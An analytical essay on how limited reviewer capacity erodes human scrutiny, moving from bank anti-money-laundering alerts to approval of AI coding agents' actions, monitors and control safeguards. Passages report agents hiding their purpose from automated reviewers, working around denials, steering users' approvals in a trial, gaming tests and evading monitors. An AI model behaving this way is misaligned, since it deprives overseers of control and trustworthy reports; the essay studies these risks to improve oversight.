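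In the statute, Congress also told regulators to consider that banks spend private money on compliance for a partly public benefit. A bank could therefore argue that it is expected under the law to limit how many alerts it reviews, and that working down a well-ranked list until its reviewers reach capacity is a better way to set that limit than an old fixed cutoff.

The counterargument is that the proposal covers how a bank divides its resources but doesn't let it choose an inadequate total. A bank can give more attention to high-risk alerts than to medium-risk ones and still have to review both. FinCEN expects the responsible officer to have adequate funds and staff. One of its examples of failing to carry out a programme is a bank that doesn't perform controls consistently or on time because its resources have become inadequate.

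Examiners would also ask whether a bank knew, or should have known, about a resource problem that could cause such a failure, and whether it dealt with the problem. FinCEN lists independent tests, backlog reports and staff concerns among the ways a bank might find out. U.S. Bank had test results and written warnings from its officers.

The proposal includes an example close to the U.S. Bank case. If testing shows that an activity is high risk and the bank keeps treating it as low risk, FinCEN would not consider the programme reasonably designed. The bank would then have failed to establish a programme, so the new limit on enforcement would not protect it.

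The limit would also apply only to actions based on the programme rule. Banks have a separate duty to report transactions of at least $5,000 that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect are illicit. If a bank's tests show that half of its unopened alerts would lead to reports, it will struggle to claim that it had no reason to look, although an unopened alert doesn't by itself prove that the bank had reason to suspect the customer. FinCEN's proposal would not change criminal liability either, and U.S. Bank paid most of the money in its case under the criminal settlement.

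The first argument is more convincing about how a bank may use its existing staff, and the second about how many staff it needs. The statute encourages banks to prioritise alerts, meaning to decide which to review first. But FinCEN has called it reckless to cap the number reviewed based on staffing, regardless of what the remaining alerts contain. A capacity cutoff both prioritises and caps alerts, so a bank has to justify its capacity as well as its ranking.

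Suppose a bank ranks 3,000 alerts a month and has staff to review the top 1,000. It also reviews a random sample of 60 from just below the cutoff. If 30 of the 60 lead to reports, the bank is in much the same position as U.S. Bank and needs more investigators. If none do, it has a reasonable case for its staffing, although it should also sample the alerts further down.

Results in between are harder to judge. If three of the 60 lead to reports and the other skipped alerts are similar, the bank is missing about 100 reportable cases a month. To find them all, it would have to triple its reviews, with about 20 extra reviews for each additional report. Neither FinCEN nor New York sets a figure at which a bank may stop, so the bank has to decide in advance what result would lead it to hire more people, and be ready to defend that choice to an examiner.

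The bank also has to revisit the decision as the number of alerts grows. If a team can review 70% of its alerts and the volume rises by 47%, the increase that U.S. Bank's officer predicted in 2009, the same team can review only 48%. The capacity the bank once justified then no longer matches its risk, even if its ranking and staffing haven't changed.

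## Choosing which AI agent actions a person reviews

Reviewers' workload can grow far faster than U.S. Bank's officer expected. At one software company, the number of code changes tripled in little more than a year as developers turned to AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally checks before it joins the main code.

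By April 2026, output per developer had almost doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total volume had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
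| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the earlier shares apply to the early-2025 volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, so comments are only a rough sign of care.

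The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that both measures miss production incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

Other companies report the same shortage of reviewers. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies see human review as a bottleneck.

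In open-source AI projects, review has dropped mainly among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses more than 2,100 code repositories. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share held steady. For people running fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% before such agents were in use to below 30%. Because this group's share was already lower, agents can't explain the whole gap between it and pull requests with no sign of AI use.

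### What coding agents send to a person

Unlike a bank's alerts, which go to a shared team, a coding agent's requests usually go to whoever is running the agent. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, starts in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with a fixed boundary, where it can edit chosen folders but has limited access to anything else. OpenAI says users can set Codex to ask before running any command outside a trusted list, to ask only when it needs to cross the boundary, or never to ask.

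OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends most of Codex's approval requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. These include requests to run commands that need wider permissions, edit files outside the chosen folders and visit new websites. Requests to control apps on the user's computer still go to the user. If the reviewer agent denies an action, Codex has to find a safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

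*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer agent checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

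In Claude Code, the user's and organisation's rules come before the automated classifier. According to Anthropic, a rule can block a type of action or require a person's approval. An organisation can also list trusted code repositories and internet domains for the classifier. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

| | Codex with Auto-review | Claude Code in auto mode |
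|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Sandbox boundary | Rules to allow, block or ask |
| Automated check | Requests to cross the boundary | Actions that the rules don't settle |
| After repeated denials | Stops the current turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

According to their developers' documentation, both products decide on each action as it arrives instead of ranking actions within a review budget. This is closer to a fixed cutoff. The limits on denials don't limit the reviewer's workload, and in Claude Code, reaching one gives the user more to review.

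Users' settings can remove most human review before a classifier runs. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had written rules broad enough to let Claude Code run almost any code, such as one allowing every Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules among OpenAI's staff. Claude Code now ignores such broad rules in auto mode, and OpenAI advises users to allow specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests.

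A ranking would do little for a developer who gets three requests in 10,000 actions. It would matter more if a company sent its requests to a central team. At the rates in OpenAI's snapshot, 500 developers whose agents each took 10,000 actions a day would produce 1,500 requests a day, which would take 125 hours to review at five minutes each. Without the reviewer agent, there would be 360,000 requests a day, far too many for any ranking to make up for the lack of staff.

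### Holding back the riskiest code changes at Meta

The closest industrial precedent for ranking agent actions is at Meta, which scores code changes by risk and holds back a chosen share of them. Meta has long frozen its code at sensitive times such as Black Friday. At one stage, experts listed risky parts of the code and froze every change to them, even edits to comments. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) describes the replacement, which scores each change by how likely it is to cause a severe fault for users.

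On ordinary days, Meta holds back no changes because of their score. It holds the riskiest 5% on weekends, 10% when a fault would affect users moderately, and 50% when it would affect them severely. Someone whose change is held can wait until the freeze ends, revise the code to lower its score, or ask a manager for an exception.

Holding a random 5% of changes would catch about 5% of the incidents that changes cause. Abreu and colleagues tested how much better the score would do on 181,052 past changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. They compared a language model trained on past changes and incidents with the model then in use, a logistic regression based on facts such as the size of the change and the author's experience.

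| Share held | Changes held | Incidents captured, model in use | Incidents captured, language model | Changes held per incident captured, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,053 | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 18,105 | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 90,526 | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Raising the share of changes held from 10% to 50% with the language model captures another 141 incidents, but it means holding more than 500 extra changes for each one. Meta accepts that tradeoff only when a fault would be especially damaging.

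An incident counts as "captured" if the change that caused it was among those held. The test doesn't show that a reviewer would have found the fault. If the author just waited until Monday, the same fault could still reach users, though more engineers would be there to fix it.

Under its weekend rule, Meta holds more code changes because fewer engineers are available to deal with faults. U.S. Bank responded to its shortage of investigators in the opposite way, by examining fewer alerts. Meta can hold more changes because most of them can wait two days, but an AI agent halfway through a customer's request often can't wait that long.

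Meta also has better data than most agent operators. Its experts trace each incident to a cause, and the training data contained 1,981 changes that had led to incidents. Anthropic had only 52 real examples for measuring how many dangerous actions its early classifier missed.

Meta has since used the score to let more changes through and to add reviewers. It reports that the score allowed it to eliminate major code freezes (Meta, 2025). During one partner event in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on users.

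Meta tried adding an expert reviewer to the riskiest 5% of code changes, along with a warning that the author could bypass by giving a reason. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this with more than 15,000 changes. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold increased by 9.56%, and review time rose by 0.45%. This is good evidence that extra attention changed what authors did, but weaker evidence that it reduced incidents, because the trial's outcome was predicted risk.

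By 2026, Meta was also using the score to decide which changes needed no human review at all. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. For a change written by an AI agent, it checks three things:

- The change must come from an approved source and avoid restricted code.
- Its risk score must be low enough. For agent tasks with a good safety record, the safest 50% of changes qualify. For others, only the safest 20% do.
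- A language model must read the code, classify every part of it as safe and have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any check goes to a person. Each type of task has a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000 changes. A person can still reject an approved change during a short delay before release.

RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. Engineers reversed the released changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. Lower rates are expected, because RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. The rates show that RADAR can identify a large group of low-risk changes, but not whether human review would have made those changes safer.

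During the rollout, Meta relaxed the score threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no decline in safety, but other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Like a capacity cutoff, a threshold based on rank can also fail to reflect an overall rise in risk. If new tools made every change riskier, the safest half would still qualify unless Meta compared new changes with a fixed older set.

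### What an operator can do when the queue is full

Suppose a company's agents produce 300 requests a day and its reviewers can handle 200. Each of the remaining 100 has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of harm, for a total expected loss of $5,000 a day. Delaying a request by one day costs $10, refusing a harmless action costs $30 in lost work, and each additional human review costs $20. The table uses these invented figures to compare six responses.

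| Response | Who bears the cost | What happens to the unreviewed risk | Cost on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the actions pass | Whoever the harmful actions hurt | All of it remains | $5,000 |
| Hold them | Users waiting for the work | It waits with the actions | $1,000 |
| Refuse them | Users whose harmless work stops | It disappears, unless the agent finds another harmful route | $2,970 |
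| Slow or pause agents | The company, through lost output | It stops growing | $1,000 |
| Add reviewers | The company, through wages | It falls to what the new reviewers miss | $2,000 |
| Use an automated reviewer | The company pays to run it, and others suffer from its mistakes | It falls to what the automated reviewer misses | About $530 |

The figure for pausing applies if the company can pause its least important agents, whose work is worth only $10 an action. The figure for adding reviewers applies if they catch every harmful action. The automated reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and the $530 doesn't include the cost of running it.

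**Letting actions pass** without review is the easiest choice to make without noticing. He and colleagues found that the software company kept up with its pull requests mainly by letting more of them skip human review, and late in the study it began approving some automatically. The people who benefit from faster work may not be the ones harmed by a mistake. If an agent sends the wrong customer data to a supplier, for example, those customers bear part of the loss. Letting an action pass is most defensible when the company can easily reverse it.

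**Holding** requests stays cheap only if the queue soon clears. If another 100 are left over each day, 500 are waiting by the fifth day, and the delay then costs $5,000 a day. The company still has to review them eventually. Delaying some actions, such as a security fix, also becomes more dangerous with time.

When a request can't wait for a reviewer, refusing it limits the harm, which is why SARC denies requests that expire. But an agent that still has a task to finish may try to reach the same result another way. Codex's instructions forbid workarounds after a denial, and Codex stops the turn if denials continue. Without such rules, one refused request could lead to several new ones and lengthen the queue.

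A company can **slow or pause its agents**, which a bank can't do with criminals. In the earlier queue with five reviewers, cutting arrivals by about 16% removed most of the wait. If the company cuts arrivals by slowing agents rather than raising the cutoff, the agents do less work, but the company skips no reviews. Reviewers still have to decide on the actions already in the queue.

**Adding reviewers** costs less than the expected harm in the example, but it takes time because new reviewers must know the systems well enough to recognise a dangerous action. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage from a change could spread. If the extra reviewers caught half the harmful actions, wages and remaining harm would total $4,500 a day, only slightly less than the cost of letting every action pass.

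*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams in which most agents need some of a developer's time for supervision, so staff time limits how many agents a team can run. Agents that review code or check its security need no supervision. Across 432 scenarios, the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs, yet bugs that reached users were still the largest cost. The result depends on assumed error rates and prices, but it suggests that a company should budget for checking agents' work as well as for producing it.

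**Using an automated reviewer** costs the least in the example if it catches at least about 81% of harmful actions. Below that rate, pausing unimportant agents would cost less. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer agent denied 90.3% of synthetic actions in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of those caused by several kinds of *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Because these cases were constructed, misses could be more or less common in real use.

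Codex's automated reviewer checks only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so some risks never reach it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its purpose could act inside the boundary or make a harmful request look harmless. A model that reviews its own code may also overlook the same mistake it made when writing it. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.

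An operator can combine these responses by type of action. It could let reversible actions pass after an automated check, hold changes that can wait, and pause agents before reviewers fall behind on irreversible actions.

### Setting a maximum load for each reviewer

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable review load for each person, by risk level and time period. Whenever the load exceeds that limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the document for Australia's industry department, which published it with Australia's AI Safety Institute in August 2026.

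None of those responses lets the extra actions through without review. A shortage of reviewers therefore limits how much the agents do, but doesn't reduce the share of risky actions that people check. In the earlier invented test with planted errors, each reviewer could do 24 careful reviews a shift, so five reviewers could do 120. If agents sent 150 risky requests, the operator would have to remove or delay 30 of them, or find two more reviewers.

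The Gradient Institute recommends that people review only actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions. How an operator assigns actions to risk levels therefore matters as much as the maximum load it sets for reviewers. An operator that moved actions into the low-risk level whenever the queue grew would stay within its limit, but it would be adjusting the amount of review to match its staffing, much as U.S. Bank did.

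The report recommends watching for reviewer overload by tracking how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each request and how often reviewers catch planted errors. It also suggests giving some past cases to people with ample time and comparing their decisions with those made under normal pressure, to measure how much workload affects accuracy. Reviewers should also be able to stop an agent or reverse its actions, because approving or rejecting single requests may not be enough once something has gone wrong.

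The recommendation is practical, but it includes no figure for a sustainable load, so each organisation has to find its own. It also includes no trial showing that such limits prevent harm. Pausing agents will be unpopular with the people waiting for their output.

### When the work of reviewing makes reviewers worse

A maximum load is most useful if a person's capacity stays roughly the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent products reduce that capacity. The user has to pursue a goal, follow a long stream of technical steps and judge the safety of each request, all at once. The agent produces this material faster than the user can read it, and mostly determines what the user sees. Users also lose skills, and they know less about the state of the system when they have to step in.

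The pull request data support part of this account, since reviewers at the software company added many silent approvals as volume rose. But He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month. After adjusting for size, the AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Reviewers were not paying less attention to AI-written changes than to others, so volume may explain more of the decline in commented reviews than lost skill does.

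Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened in a particular product. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer then trains the agent on approvals, the agent learns to produce more plans like it, and later reviewers find mistakes harder to notice. A developer could reduce this risk by checking a sample of approvals before using them for training.

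One objection is that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a result for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act partway through a plan the person may not have followed. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but point out that people often don't read explanations closely and that explanations don't give tired people a rest.

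The proposed changes affect both the product and the reviewer's job. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. Organisations could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also separate the reviewer from the person who benefits from approval. In Codex and Claude Code, the reviewer is usually the person who wants the task finished.

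Another proposal is *batch review*, in which an agent completes a set of related changes before a person reviews them together. This would also make ranking easier, because the reviewer could start with the riskiest change in the batch. It works only if nothing in the batch takes effect before review, so it suits code in a sandbox better than payments or emails.

Automated review can leave people with little recent practice at judging the requests that still reach them. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user sees only three requests out of 10,000 actions, and these are probably among the hardest to judge. Going back to sending the user all 720 requests would not fix this if people approve most of them by habit. The Gradient Institute suggests reserving some decisions for people, even when a system could make them, so that people keep their skills.

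If Mitchell and colleagues are right about lost skill, an operator would have to remeasure each reviewer's capacity every few months by repeating the planted-error test. If the catch rate fell, the operator would have to lower the reviewer's maximum load or retrain the reviewer.

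## Is it sound to let reviewer capacity set the level of scrutiny?

When reviewers can no longer keep up, an operator has to hire more of them, slow its agents, or let people check a smaller share of the risky actions. Under a capacity cutoff, that share shrinks automatically, and a good ranking isn't enough to make this acceptable.

### The argument for

The argument for letting capacity set the cutoff has five premises:

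1. In the short run, a team can do only so many reviews.
2. A review is worth the loss it prevents.
3. The ranking is accurate near the cutoff.
4. The harm left in the unreviewed alerts is tolerable, or something other than human review contains it.
5. Whoever set the review capacity knew what it would leave out.

Limited capacity, an agreed value for each review and an accurate ranking are enough to justify using 100 available reviews on the 100 highest-ranked alerts. Showing that 100 reviews are enough also requires the premises about tolerable harm and informed staffing. Those premises depend not on the ranking but on how much harm people choose to tolerate and whether they choose to find out what a staffing level will miss before they approve it.

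Turan defends part of this argument for AI agents. Human attention is treated as a budget, and each approval request from an automated guard uses up some of it. In one simulation, an attacker hides a malicious action behind many harmless ones, and the reviewer can do 25 careful reviews. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough for the attack to succeed about 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the attack keeps failing until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. By about 250 harmless actions, both guards do equally badly. The result supports limiting requests to what a reviewer can handle, but it depends on the same assumed fatigue curve as Turan's other findings.

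Besanson also lets capacity influence which actions go to a person, because too many requests make reviewers less reliable. But designers must declare the cutoff in the system's specification and set it together with the staffing. If reviewers take so long to respond that an action can no longer be undone, the operator has to add reviewers, change the rule, block that type of action or deny it by default. Capacity can therefore shape the rule in advance, but a backlog doesn't allow an action that needs approval to go ahead without it.

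### How well the premises hold up

Reviewer capacity is fixed on any given day, but an organisation can change it over a year, and a company that runs agents can also change how much they submit. Naito calculates that if a workload grows by 30% a year and capacity stays constant, even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones overload by only 11.4 years. Raising the score cutoff is a one-off cut of this kind. A limit on submissions stops the growth, as long as each submission takes no longer to review. A shortage of reviewers that lasts for years is therefore partly the company's own decision.

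For most payments, the loss a review prevents is a good measure of the review's value. But this measure leaves out what the team learns, the practice the reviewer gets, and legal duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Besanson takes this to mean that a reviewer must be available when a request arrives. On that reading, low expected losses would not by themselves excuse a lack of reviewers.

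Rankings may be less accurate near the cutoff than at the top. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each of its own conversations for possible misuse and gives it a priority score for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high-priority, but 78% of all those the classifier flagged. If a quarter of the classifier's flagged conversations were high-priority, the rate for the rest would be about 73%. The method therefore misses a larger share of the less serious cases, and the cutoff falls among these if a team has time to review all the serious ones. These rates measure agreement with another model, so the true detection rates could differ.

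If a team can review very few alerts, its monitoring has to be accurate at the very top of the ranking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that Anthropic has published about its internal agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 after further automated filtering and summarising. That is about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so evidence that a monitor flags most serious cases doesn't show whether it can pick out the few that most need human review.

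That small share doesn't prove that Anthropic reviews too little, since nearly all the flags may be false alarms. To find out, people would have to read a random sample of the rest. Even if they read 600 and found none harmful, up to about 500 harmful transcripts a week could remain among the 100,000.

Whether the remaining harm is tolerable depends partly on whether the organisation counts harm per action or in total. Suppose agents' error rate halves while their output triples. Each action is safer, but the number of errors rises by half. Naito argues for counting the total where errors can be severe or irreversible.

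An organisation may also rely on automated monitors to contain what reviewers skip. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. Pistillo and colleagues add that monitoring has gaps. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors most, but not all, of the settings where it uses its models.

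A flag also doesn't stop the harm immediately. In one incident, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

The premise that staffing decisions are informed is often the weakest. Managers usually set staffing for months at a time, before they know how many alerts will arrive. They may also not know how well the reviewers do. For example, they might know that reviewers read 50 transcripts a week but not what the reviewers miss. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

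### The argument against: a day with twice the alerts

Suppose every group in the four-group example doubles while the team stays the same size. The team still ranks by expected loss and chooses at random between tied alerts.

| | Normal day | Doubled day |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reviews | 100 | 100 |
| Staff time | Just under 17 hours | Just under 17 hours |
| Harmful items found, on average | 12 or 13 | 12 or 13 |
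| Loss prevented | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Capacity cutoff | $500 | $500 |
| Alerts worth reviewing but skipped | 80 | 260 |
| Expected loss in those skipped alerts | $16,000 | $82,000 |

As in the earlier, smaller surge, the team's own results look the same as usual. But an alert worth reviewing now has a 28% chance of getting a review, down from 56%. The 260 missing reviews would cost $5,200 and prevent $82,000 in losses.

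Critics of capacity cutoffs can use this example to object that the standard of scrutiny falls whenever alert volume grows, that nobody has to approve the change, and that the usual workload figures don't reveal it. They can also object that, if the alerts come from AI agents, the company that profits from more agent actions also decides how many reviewers to employ.

Doubling is a modest assumption for agents. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Not all of that code needs the same review, but a staffing level that was reasonable two years ago is a poor guide to the right level now.

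Naito explains why an institution may not notice the decline. Suppose reviewers can check 800 items a month, 2% of items contain an error, and reviewers find every error in the items they check. If 1,000 items arrive in a month, they find 16 errors and miss 4. If 4,000 arrive, they still find 16 but miss 64. Managers who respond only to the errors reviewers find would see no reason to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise warns that overload can "go silently under the radar" well before a specific failure exposes it.

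The conflict of interest grows as agents get faster. Suppose a project takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time. If agents cut the work to one hour, skipping the review would save half. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and they expect competition to push companies to remove these waits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that, as automation gets cheaper faster than human checking does, companies will have a growing incentive to deploy unchecked work and let hidden risks build up.

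*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) disputes the assumption that owners always buy too little checking. It uses an economic model of firms whose agents may pursue a proxy score instead of useful work, for example by writing code that passes tests but doesn't do what the firm needs. Owners can pay for verification that makes this harder. If all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which lowers each owner's return. The model implies that without risks shared across firms, owners may verify slightly more than is best for society.

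The result changes when a failure at one firm can contribute to losses elsewhere, because verification then makes those shared losses less likely. In the same model, moving a little money from agent capacity to verification improves welfare even where adding verification alone would not. The model concerns checks such as hidden tests, not tired human reviewers, but it suggests asking who would bear the loss from a skipped review. A company has good reason to check for errors that would harm only itself, but less reason when they would harm others.

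### Fixed cutoffs have similar problems

Defenders of ranking can reply that a fixed cutoff doesn't guarantee a constant standard either. A manager can raise it from $20 to $120, say the change will reduce false alarms, and remove group B from review without telling anyone outside the team. A fixed cutoff helps only if the manager needs someone's permission to change it.

Scrutiny can fall even if nobody changes the cutoff. On the doubled day, 360 alerts pass the $20 cutoff. If the team reviews the first 100 to arrive, it prevents about $36,700 in losses and leaves $95,300 in the queue, compared with $82,000 under the ranking. The simulated Brazilian payment queue, in which 77% of alerts expired, also resulted from a fixed rule.

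The team could try to clear the queue by working faster, but it would have less than three minutes for each alert, and the reviews may get worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the time they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Rushing could still be the better choice in the example if the hurried reviewers caught more than 38% of the harm, but the team would have to measure this before relying on it.

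The replies show that scrutiny can also fall unnoticed under a fixed cutoff, but they don't justify the fall. A fixed cutoff still has the advantage of leaving a visible backlog. A team that ranks alerts can make its shortfall as visible only by counting the alerts it skips that were worth reviewing. Several safeguards use that count or limit how far reviewer capacity can determine the level of scrutiny.

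### Reviews that can't be skipped

A mandatory review class covers actions that an organisation always wants reviewed, however heavy the workload. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that developers declare in an application's specification which actions need review, so that software pauses those actions for review. The software that coordinates the agents can also request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

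Suppose the team in the example makes group C mandatory. On a normal day, the team uses all 100 reviews on C. On the day alerts double, it reviews 100 of the 200 alerts in C and holds the other 100 transfers, about 95 of which are legitimate. The customers waiting for those transfers will complain, so the shortage becomes hard to ignore.

But nobody reviews group A on either day, so $20,000 in expected losses goes through on the doubled day. A mandatory class uses the same reviewers as everything else, so the alerts outside it get less attention as it grows. Managers can also shrink the class by relabelling actions as routine. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so any list will miss some dangerous ones.

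Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies have a public list of decisions that only people may authorise. It could include approving large training runs, deploying a model or weakening the oversight of agents. They report that Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for some decisions but hasn't said which.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure that the person decides independently. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, 86% of the time participants chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some would have chosen it anyway, but the result is a reason to test approvals as well as require them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and publishing the share that people reject.

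### A ceiling on unreviewed risk

An organisation can also decide in advance how much unreviewed risk it will accept. If it estimates that the risk is above that limit, it must add reviewers or reduce the number of actions.

Suppose the ceiling in the example is $20,000 a day, counting only alerts worth reviewing. The normal day's $16,000 is below that, but the team would exceed the ceiling if the number of alerts grew by just over 6% with the same mix. On the doubled day, the team would need 124 more reviews to get back to the ceiling, which would take about 21 hours and cost $2,480. If the alerts came from the company's own agents, the company could instead cut them to about 1,060 a day.

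The organisation has to choose whether to cap the total expected loss from skipped alerts worth reviewing or the expected loss per alert received. If volume and reviewers both doubled, the expected loss per alert would stay at $16, but the total would double to $32,000. A company would probably prefer the per-alert cap because it allows growth, while people exposed to the losses would have reason to prefer a cap on the total.

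A ceiling on losses from skipped alerts is only as reliable as the estimate of those losses. If the scores understate the risk in group D, the estimated loss from each of its alerts stays below the $20 cost of a review and doesn't count towards the ceiling, so the estimate has to include a random sample of skipped alerts. The estimate is also an average, so an organisation could stay under its ceiling for years and then lose far more in a single day from a rare disaster.

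Hiring may be too slow to bring the risk back down. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose people review 50 a week. Clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough. They want companies to report how long people take to review and fix flagged problems, so that governments can treat a sudden increase as a warning.

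Reducing the inflow takes effect sooner, but a limit on the number of requests can miss growth in the work each one requires. In Naito's example, a patent application with three claims and ten pages counts the same as one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 citations. Naito proposes estimating the load from features that software can count, then limiting the total load admitted for review. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. Naito describes the proposal as a way to gain time.

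### Logs and published figures

A log of every cutoff change would record who raised a fixed cutoff, when and why. A cutoff set by capacity changes without anyone deciding to change it, so the log would also need to include the daily cutoff and the numbers of alerts and reviews. Even then, the cutoff could mislead. It is $500 on both the normal day and the doubled day, because both days have more than 100 alerts tied at that value.

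The log also has to keep working when the system it describes fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, a model flagged 1,197 as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. This safeguard didn't depend on reviewer capacity, but it still lapsed without leaving a record. An organisation should keep the log in a separate system and have someone check that entries are still arriving.

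Publishing the value of one more review would make some shortages hard to defend. In the example, the team would have to disclose that it was declining to spend $20 on a review that would prevent $500 in losses. But the figure is the same on both days, so it shows that the team is too small but not that the shortage has got worse. The team should also publish how many more reviews are worth that much, a number that rises from 20 on the normal day to 140 on the doubled day, and the total expected loss in the alerts it skips.

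An agent operator usually can't put a dollar value on most of its reviews, but it could publish a miss rate instead. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout agents' work and reporting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This measured rate may be lower than the true one if reviewers can tell they are being tested.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports figures on how well the company oversees its agents. Pistillo and colleagues object that companies publish such figures voluntarily and irregularly, and that each company uses its own measures, so outsiders can't compare them. They want the US government to set a common standard and outside assessors to check the numbers. Publishing the figures puts pressure on a company only if readers can tell a bad figure from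 a good one and can respond to it.

### Who decides how many reviewers to employ

The most direct way to address the conflict of interest is to let someone who doesn't profit from volume set the review capacity. That person could report to the board and have a separate budget. A different job title is not enough, since at U.S. Bank the chief compliance officer fitted the monitoring to the existing staff.

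Complete separation also has a drawback, because someone who is blamed for every missed fraud but not for review expenses or delays will tend to ask for too many reviews. In the example, that could mean reviewing group D, which costs twice as much as it saves. The board could avoid this by approving the ceiling on unreviewed risk and letting the independent officer decide how many reviewers are needed to stay below it.

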